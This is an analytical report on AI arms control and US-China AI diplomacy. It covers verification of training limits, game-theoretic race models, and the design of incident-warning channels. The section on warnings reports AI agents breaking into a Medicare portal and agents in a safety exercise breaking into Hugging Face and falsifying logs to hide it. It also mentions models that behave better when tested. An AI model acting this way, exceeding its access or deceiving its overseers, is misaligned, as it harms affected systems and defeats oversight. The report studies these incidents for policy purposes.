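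The two reports largely agree about the technology but draw different conclusions about an early agreement. Scher and Thiergart think verification would probably be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because physical access can substitute for missing technology. Access can do this for detecting violations but not for protecting secrets, since inspectors who can walk through a data center, or read the code running there, may learn a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. The checks that would protect secrets are mostly unfinished, and the checks that are ready depend on intrusive visits or on people willing to talk. Until that changes, AI agreements will face the same trade-off between transparency and security as other arms agreements.

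Having several layers should help. If each of the six independently missed half of all violations, fewer than 2% would get past all of them. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For instance, devices attached to known chips cannot report on hidden ones, so a secret stockpile would defeat several layers at once. Scher and Thiergart also warn that many small sites might train a large model together. Baker and colleagues' scheme deals only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it largely leaves out the sites of a few dozen chips that the draft treaty would forbid.

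Another problem with security features in chips is that one side may have designed the chips the other side must trust. Letting each side choose some chips at random to dismantle would deter crude tampering. This would work less well than it does for a circuit of 500 visible parts, because an AI chip has billions of parts too small to inspect one by one.

### Technologies that resist control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are pessimistic about AI agreements. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. For each, they asked how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

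**How dual use affects arms control, with examples**

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone", and anti-satellite weapons are an example. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet side wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove they would not use it as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible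 to verify, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space. The two governments signed agreements on missiles during the same period, so hostility alone cannot explain the failures.

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of satellites, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses beyond these and usually occupies its own sites. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but did not mention any danger to the rest of their defenses. West Germany and many other countries accepted inspections.

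Coe and Vaynman emphasized better satellites to explain why the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe add that satellite photographs of Soviet rockets had also become easier to interpret. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space flights, but by the time of SALT I its missiles were in silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different.

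AI seems to belong in the dead zone. An observer may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and armies and businesses are adopting AI for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

Confidential checking could weaken half of this argument. A technology with many uses is risky to inspect only because inspectors see more than they need to. If inspectors could learn only that a training run stayed below a limit, AI would be more like nuclear technology, which needs close monitoring but at a risk states can accept. None of the negotiators in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone had a working method of this kind, so their failures do not show that such a method would fail. The sample also includes only five technologies, and one of them, biotechnology, does have a treaty, although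 without reliable verification.

Confidential checking is less useful for telling military AI from civilian AI. A limit on computing covers both, so no one has to tell them apart, but states then have to give up civilian models as well as military ones. A ban on military uses alone would let states keep their civilian models, but repeating part of a training run would not help enforce it, because this can show how much computing went into a model but not whether someone will later use it to plan delivery routes or bombing raids.

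Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behavior than possession. For example, two rivals could promise not to use AI against each other's power grids. Neither would need to inspect the other's data centers to notice a blackout, though it might struggle to prove who caused it. But a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many cyberattacks, but not for the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent, because they expect a failure to be irreversible.

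## Does seeing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

An inspector who checked training runs in confidence would learn whether a rival was keeping an agreement, but not how capable its AI was. Researchers who model AI races disagree about whether rivals should also know each other's capabilities. In some models, states take less care over safety when they learn how close their rival is. In others, hidden progress is the danger, because no state will hold back if its rival could be secretly getting ahead.

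### The argument for knowing less

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the case for ignorance with a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*η* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

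Suppose two teams have full enmity and *µ* is 2. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, so neither knows who is ahead. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. Neither team cuts its safety, so there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety. In equilibrium, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The stronger team always wins, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. The overall risk of disaster is 33%.

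If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and it would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.1. The overall risk rises to 42%.

**The winner's level of safety in two races**

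| Capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Making capabilities public makes the close race far more dangerous and the unequal one safer. In this example the harm outweighs the benefit on average, but in other cases it doesn't. If enmity and *µ* are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, although their summary says only that more information increases the danger. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

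In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", complete ignorance is the safest case, with a risk of 50% even in the second example. The paper placed AI researchers in 2013 close to this case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly, so it is more useful to compare the cases where capabilities are private and where they are public.

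### How much a small lead matters

The highest score always wins in that model, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. State *i* has a capability *x<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and *µ*, chooses a safety level *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and performs at *k<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*. Its chance of beating state *j* is

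Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*mk<sub>i</sub>*) / [exp(*mk<sub>i</sub>*) + exp(*mk<sub>j</sub>*)]

and its expected payoff is

*s<sub>i</sub>* Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) *s<sub>j</sub>* Pr(*j* wins).

The new element is decisiveness (*m*), which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 50.

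Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both have chosen safety level *s*. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs* to it. But it loses *ε* in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 2/(*mη*). If that figure is above 1, both states choose full safety.

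**A race between two states that know they are equal (enmity 0.9)**

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety each state chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 96% |

A known gap between the states reduces the danger. At a decisiveness of 6, the risk falls from 63% when the states are equal to 46% when one is ahead by 0.5, and to about 10% when it is ahead by 1. The laggard has less to gain by cutting corners, and the leader can take more care.

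Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race with private capabilities, the more capable state nearly always wins and is also the more careful one, so disclosure would only add the danger of close races. In a less decisive race, weak and careless states win more often, so it helps to show them that they are too far behind to gain much by taking risks. Close rivals also have less reason to cut safety, because a small lead is worth little.

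In the main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier condition once decisiveness exceeds about 6. Two states drawn from that range differ by 0.48 on average, and at a decisiveness of 6, a state with that lead would win about 95% of the time if both took equal care. So public information does net harm only when a typical leader is almost sure to win. As in the earlier model, states that don't even know their own capabilities are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

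In the main version of the model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. Real rivals may both run dangerous tests, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the risk. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices and takes less care. If states know nothing about capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses 45% less safety than in the main version, provided it was not already at the maximum there.

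### Sputnik, South Africa and the missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with past races. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower had given the American program low priority. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, its progress became plain to everyone, and Eisenhower sped up the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American launch failed that December, and the first success came in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its program did not prompt rivals to build their own.

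These cases fit the theory but don't test it, because South Africa differed from the Soviet Union in much more than its secrecy. One example of each situation isn't enough to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the other differences.

The missile gap, another of their examples, points to a weakness in the model. American officials cut corners because they thought they were behind, when they were ahead. In the model, every state that knows its own capability also knows the true odds of facing a stronger or weaker rival, so a whole government cannot be misled about those odds. Advocates of openness expect correcting such mistakes to be one of its main benefits. The model leaves this benefit out, so it may make disclosure look worse than it is.

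### Seeing whether a rival is still holding back

So far each state has made only one choice. In a longer race, a state can also respond to what its rival does. Suppose two states repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, earning 3 a round each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer earns 4. Each values the next round at 0.9 of the present one. They agree to hold back until one sees the other racing, and then to race forever. A state that races secretly gets 4 a round until its rival notices and 2 a round afterwards. It gains from doing so only if its rival takes seven or more rounds to notice.

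Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this problem when the race is dangerous. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1, and determine a safety threshold, the highest level of capability that the world can handle without risk. If the more advanced firm exceeds this threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means letting capability rise along the threshold at speed *g*.

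A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate *β*. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5, and the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold.

**What two firms at the safety threshold can sustain**

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Stable behavior |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing |
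| Above 1 | pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than that, racing is better even for the two firms together. The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the risk is between the two boundaries, each firm does best to race if the other races and to pace if the other paces, as in a stag hunt.

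Pacing is harder when one firm starts ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits only if waiting is worth more to it than keeping its lead. A leading state might find it very hard to accept that waiting is worth more.

### How long progress stays hidden

AI developers often have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag before a new model becomes visible to the rival. During the lag, a firm can race while appearing to pace. By the time the rival sees this and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that the rival cannot close.

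With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster risk of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Secret racing is worth only 0.34 if the rival notices at once, but its value approaches 0.42 as the lag before the rival notices grows. Secret racing becomes worth more than pacing when the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time. If the risk is 0.6 instead, this happens at a lag of only 0.09, because the firms have less to fear from a race. The firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the risk is above 1, but they can't sustain it at all if the risk is below 0.5.

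Visibility makes restraint possible here but not certain. Whatever the lag in seeing each other's progress, both firms may still race simply because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator of advanced AI models, such as METR, follow their internal progress.

Two assumptions matter a great deal here. The first is that a hidden model creates no danger until its developer deploys it, whereas a real one might cause an accident inside the laboratory. The second is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Two governments might see each other's progress perfectly and still disagree about how far AI can safely go, and each could then accuse the other of racing.

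The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are profit-maximizing firms. In a footnote, they say only that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition." States could respond to cheating with sanctions or sabotage as well as faster research, and these extra threats might deter cheating even with longer lags. States might also care more than firms do about being ahead. At full enmity, a state would gain nothing from a safe world in which its rival led.

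### When faster detection makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, gives a more complicated answer. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. When each firm is certain that the other is rational, a shorter delay makes the race safer. In one example, the firms can sustain endless racing only if a stop takes more than 15 units of time to detect on average.

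The result changes if each firm fears that the other will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together would be worth about 10 and racing forever about 1.2, so even a small chance of success may justify stopping.

**How the speed of detection affects two distrustful firms**

| Average time to detect a stop | Possible outcomes |
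|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | both race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 | rational firms may stop, one following the other |

In the middle row, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop. Faster news makes this waiting less dangerous, so neither firm is willing to stop at an agreed time. When news travels faster still, a firm can stop first at little risk, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

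This warning probably applies less to a temporary pause than to a permanent halt, because a state that can resume development risks less by stopping first. But it still suggests that some improvements in monitoring may not help, especially modest ones made when trust is very low.

### Doubt about the technology itself

Rivals may be uncertain about the technology as well as about each other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

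In the model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely has a benefit of 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale. The table gives the results for two equally capable states when the loser gets nothing.

**When a pause is the better choice**

| | Low uncertainty (0.1) | Moderate uncertainty (0.2) |
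|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing against a state that pauses | 82% | 68% |
| Catastrophe cost above which pausing is best if the rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.76 |
| Catastrophe cost above which pausing is best if the rival races | 8.86 | 2.16 |

The calculation supports a different conclusion from the one Roussel and colleagues draw. Their measure of uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness, so 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10 and 0.2 to 5. Changing this measure changes how much an advantage matters, but one of the two states always wins. If there were doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, such as a 30% chance that nobody could build it, the prize and the catastrophe would both be 30% less likely, and the comparison between racing and pausing would stay the same.

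Roussel and colleagues' result is still useful for understanding decisiveness. It agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that states have more reason for restraint when a race is less decisive, meaning that small advantages count for less. It does not show that rivals should hide their capabilities, because both states in the model know the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this gap would also favor a pause, but they have not tested this. The results on disclosure suggest that the effect of uncertainty would depend on how decisive the race was.

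### Why the models disagree

In the two models that warn against disclosure, each player learns its rival's capability, which is fixed, and then makes a single choice. It can use the information to compete but not to reward restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms choose repeatedly and learn whether the other is still holding back, so each can hold back on condition that the other does. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from whether players learn a rival's position in the race or its conduct.

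A state could reveal its conduct, but not directly its position, by proving that none of its training runs had exceeded an agreed limit. But rivals can sometimes infer position from conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability is its starting point plus all its progress since, so anyone who knows where a rival began and how fast it has moved can work out where it is now. A yes-or-no check on a limit reveals less than a report on speed, and it would not reveal an unknown starting gap.

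Information about a rival's conduct is useful only if a state can respond in time. If the first successful system settles the race permanently, a state that discovers cheating afterwards can do nothing about it, so the one-choice models fit better. The repeated model fits better if progress comes in many steps and a state that discovers cheating can still catch up or penalize its rival.

One experiment suggests that seeing a rival's choices can push people toward either safe or unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. Participants were more likely to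 choose unsafe development after seeing their opponent do so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose it. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

That last tendency conflicts with the idea that a state will compete less once it learns it is far behind, but the evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Every participant could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment did not compare open races with hidden ones. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

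### What to measure

The most important unknown in deciding whether to reveal capabilities is decisiveness, or how much a lead improves the leader's odds of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, it equals the logarithm of those odds divided by the size of the lead. If a leader who is ahead by 0.1 wins 60% of the time, decisiveness is about 4, and revealing capabilities would be safer in their main example. If the same leader wins 75% of the time, decisiveness is about 11, and concealing them would be safer.

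Researchers could begin by recording how often the leading developer is still ahead a year later. However, they could not use benchmark scores directly in the formula. In the model, a laggard could close a lead of 0.1 by accepting a risk of disaster ten percentage points higher. Measuring leads this way would require evidence on how much time developers save by skipping tests and other precautions.

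Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how sure scientists are about the path ahead. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American government later spent far more on winning the race. Scientists' certainty is a reasonable clue, but it can mislead because they may be sure that a technology is coming soon and still have no idea who will build it first.

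For restraint over time, the most useful comparison is between the visibility lag and the time a rival needs to respond. Developers could measure the lag by recording when each internal model reached a given level and when outsiders learned of it. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the present lag. The limit of 0.61 in the example above rests on illustrative numbers, and converting it into months would require real values for growth, risk and impatience. A three-month lag might be harmless if a secret racer gained little in that time, but disastrous if AI was speeding up its own development.

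Governments' beliefs matter as much as the technology. Applying the models requires knowing how likely each side thinks a disaster is, how much it values a rival's safe success, and how likely it thinks that rival is ever to stop. Leaders have reasons to misstate all of these in public, so safety budgets and delays to promising AI systems would be better evidence than speeches.

Researchers could also compare how much safety testing developers did before and after learning that a rival was closer than they had thought, or further behind. The one-choice models predict less testing after news that the rival is closer and more after news that it is further behind. If developers were pacing each other, neither kind of news should affect testing much unless it also showed that the rival had sped up.

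## Can a shared AI danger bring the United States and China to cooperate?

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorized talks between their governments on the dangers of AI. Three years later the two countries have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents but have not published rules for doing so.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

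The two sides had also come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and wanted a specialized channel on AI safety, while China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks. The Chinese government afterwards called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China-US Focus notes that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. Another commentary in China-US Focus blames the American attempt to discuss AI safety separately from technology controls, which it calls "engaging in dialogue while simultaneously engaging in suppression".

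Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, in The Standard, describes a narrower agreement that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Under that version, an AI system could still interpret radar data and recommend a launch. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had much reason to give up control of the launch decision. Neither had to show the other anything, and neither can tell from outside whether the other is keeping the promise.

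### The alarm over Mythos

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Then the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company did not release it to the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that May. The contacts soon became public because American officials described them to reporters before Trump arrived.

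During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep such models away from "non-state actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks then slipped by several months because the two sides disagreed about scope and timing, according to a Korean news report by 최, *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. Officials made the first session part of trade negotiations in September.

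### Two official texts

Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed to. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

**The September 2026 agreement in each government's words**

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established" | the two sides "agree" to establish it |
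| Its subject | "SI" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI. World Journal's *下個月「美中AI對話」將討論什麼？* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but the ministry's own text kept the usual term. The difference probably doesn't affect the channel's scope, because the Trump administration uses SI for AI in general.

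According to a statement from China's commerce ministry, summarized in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The dialogue therefore has senior leaders who meet often, but the people who handle warnings about dangerous software also negotiate tariffs. A government angry about chip controls might be tempted to let the AI talks lapse along with the trade talks.

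Neither text defines an incident. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### The unwritten understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Officials had hoped to have a basic framework for handling AI crises ready by then. Instead, Bessent said on television the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

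VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese public therefore heard of a general principle rather than the military commitment described to the American public. If the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no written text to consult.

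Bessent himself described the agreement in two ways, as human involvement in "any military decisions" and as a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing one target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a clear rule might achieve little, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in it but may not be deciding anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

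The next session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place, since neither side was known to have announced a result.

Relations since the Shenzhen summit have been mixed. Trump and Xi agreed there to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", Global Times reports. But that same week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. On December 1 China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress China's AI industry, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree among themselves, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official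 says* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

### How one warning might work

In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

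Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

The American government could not warn China until it knew about the breach. Paul Triolo, the China specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. A three-month delay like the one in Australia would give China time to find the intruder and draw its own conclusions.

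Someone would then have to decide whether the breach was serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a report would likely be triggered whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Chinese negotiators want to settle which events count, how quickly a government must report them and what happens if it doesn't, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*.

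A government that decides for itself whether to report a breach would often stay silent. Suppose China would mistake an unexplained breach for an attack 30% of the time, and a breach that the United States had reported 5% of the time, and that such a mistake would do the United States 20 units of harm. If China has a 40% chance of finding the breach by itself, the expected harm from silence is 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 units. The expected harm from a warning is 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, plus the harm from revealing any secrets, so a warning is better if revealing them does less than 1.4 units of harm. But if China has only a 10% chance of finding the breach, the expected harm from silence is 0.6 units, and silence is better even if the warning would reveal no secrets. Governments would therefore tend to report the breaches that their rivals were likely to discover anyway. A fixed threshold, agreed beforehand,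 is meant to prevent this.

A useful warning would specify which portal the agent entered and when, what data it copied, whether it was still active, and how to block it. American officials would prefer not to reveal how capable the model was or what it had been doing when it went astray. They might also want to withhold the flaw it had used, if American intelligence agencies were using the same flaw elsewhere.

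That flaw may be the most convincing thing the Americans could reveal, because a government that had attacked on purpose would lose its access by revealing it. Suppose China initially puts the chance of an accident at 60%. If the Americans would claim an accident 95% of the time after an accident and 90% of the time after an attack, the claim raises China's estimate only to 61%. If they would disclose the flaw 70% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time after an attack, disclosure raises the estimate from 60% to 91%.

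Activity logs are weak evidence because AI agents may falsify them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The American government might therefore pass on false records in good faith. It also could not be sure why the agent had acted as it did. The two governments could be mutually ignorant of the reason, and the American government would have to admit this in an honest message.

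China would also need to know that the message really came from Washington. Digital signatures solve most of this problem.

1. Each government generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one secret and hands the other to its rival in person.
2. The sender uses its secret key to compute a signature from the text of the warning.
3. The receiver checks the signature with the key it was given. If anyone has altered a single character, the check fails.
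4. A serial number and a time inside the message prevent anyone from sending an old warning again.

The secret keys belong on devices with no network connection, because an agent that can break into a government portal might also be able to steal a key from an office computer. The receiver could also confirm an alarming message through its embassy. A valid signature proves who sent a warning, but the warning could still be false.

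Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both countries' leaders quickly. A warning about the health portal would not need to involve them. Technical staff could send it under standing instructions, and one acknowledgment would be enough, since China could secure its portal without joint action. But the staff would have to know their counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine test messages and reports of small incidents would build that habit.

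### What Track Two has contributed

Experts and former officials from the two countries do much of the groundwork for official talks in unofficial "Track Two" meetings. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of these dialogues at think tanks and universities. Participants can discuss failures that a government would be embarrassed to admit, and they can make proposals without committing anyone to them.

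Unofficial meetings between scientists have been ahead of the official talks on some subjects. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, at the official talks in Geneva, Chinese officials treated this kind of danger as theoretical.

Track Two may do more to establish shared terms than to change minds. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, suggest that it could develop a framework for classifying weapons by degree of autonomy, using only public information. Agreed categories would help with the Shenzhen understanding, which depends on what counts as an autonomous action. Similarly, the first item Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss in November 2026 was a common scale for classifying AI risks.

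It is hard to show that the unofficial talks caused the official ones to resume. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, consulted leading Track Two participants that autumn and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months before. But participants have reason to be hopeful about their own work, and the alarm over Mythos would explain the change at least as well.

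### A modest exchange or a limit on development

The least ambitious proposal is for the two governments to share information on AI safety. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each government could describe how it tests a model without revealing the results or giving the other access to the model.

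Some tests are themselves sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains much information about building one, and a test of hacking ability may list unrepaired flaws. The safest material to share is probably general, such as how to recognize a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees dialogue as useful for building confidence.

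Others want the two countries to limit AI development itself. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban large training runs, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, exchanging testing methods will not remove it, and a warning sent after control is lost may come too late. But to limit development, each side must know how many chips the other has and what it has trained with them, and most of the confidential methods for checking this are unfinished. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

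### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states might show restraint without a treaty. A state that saw its rival close to building superintelligence would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the system. It would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first through spies and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps by bombing data centers. If each side knows that the other would do this, neither gains by rushing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

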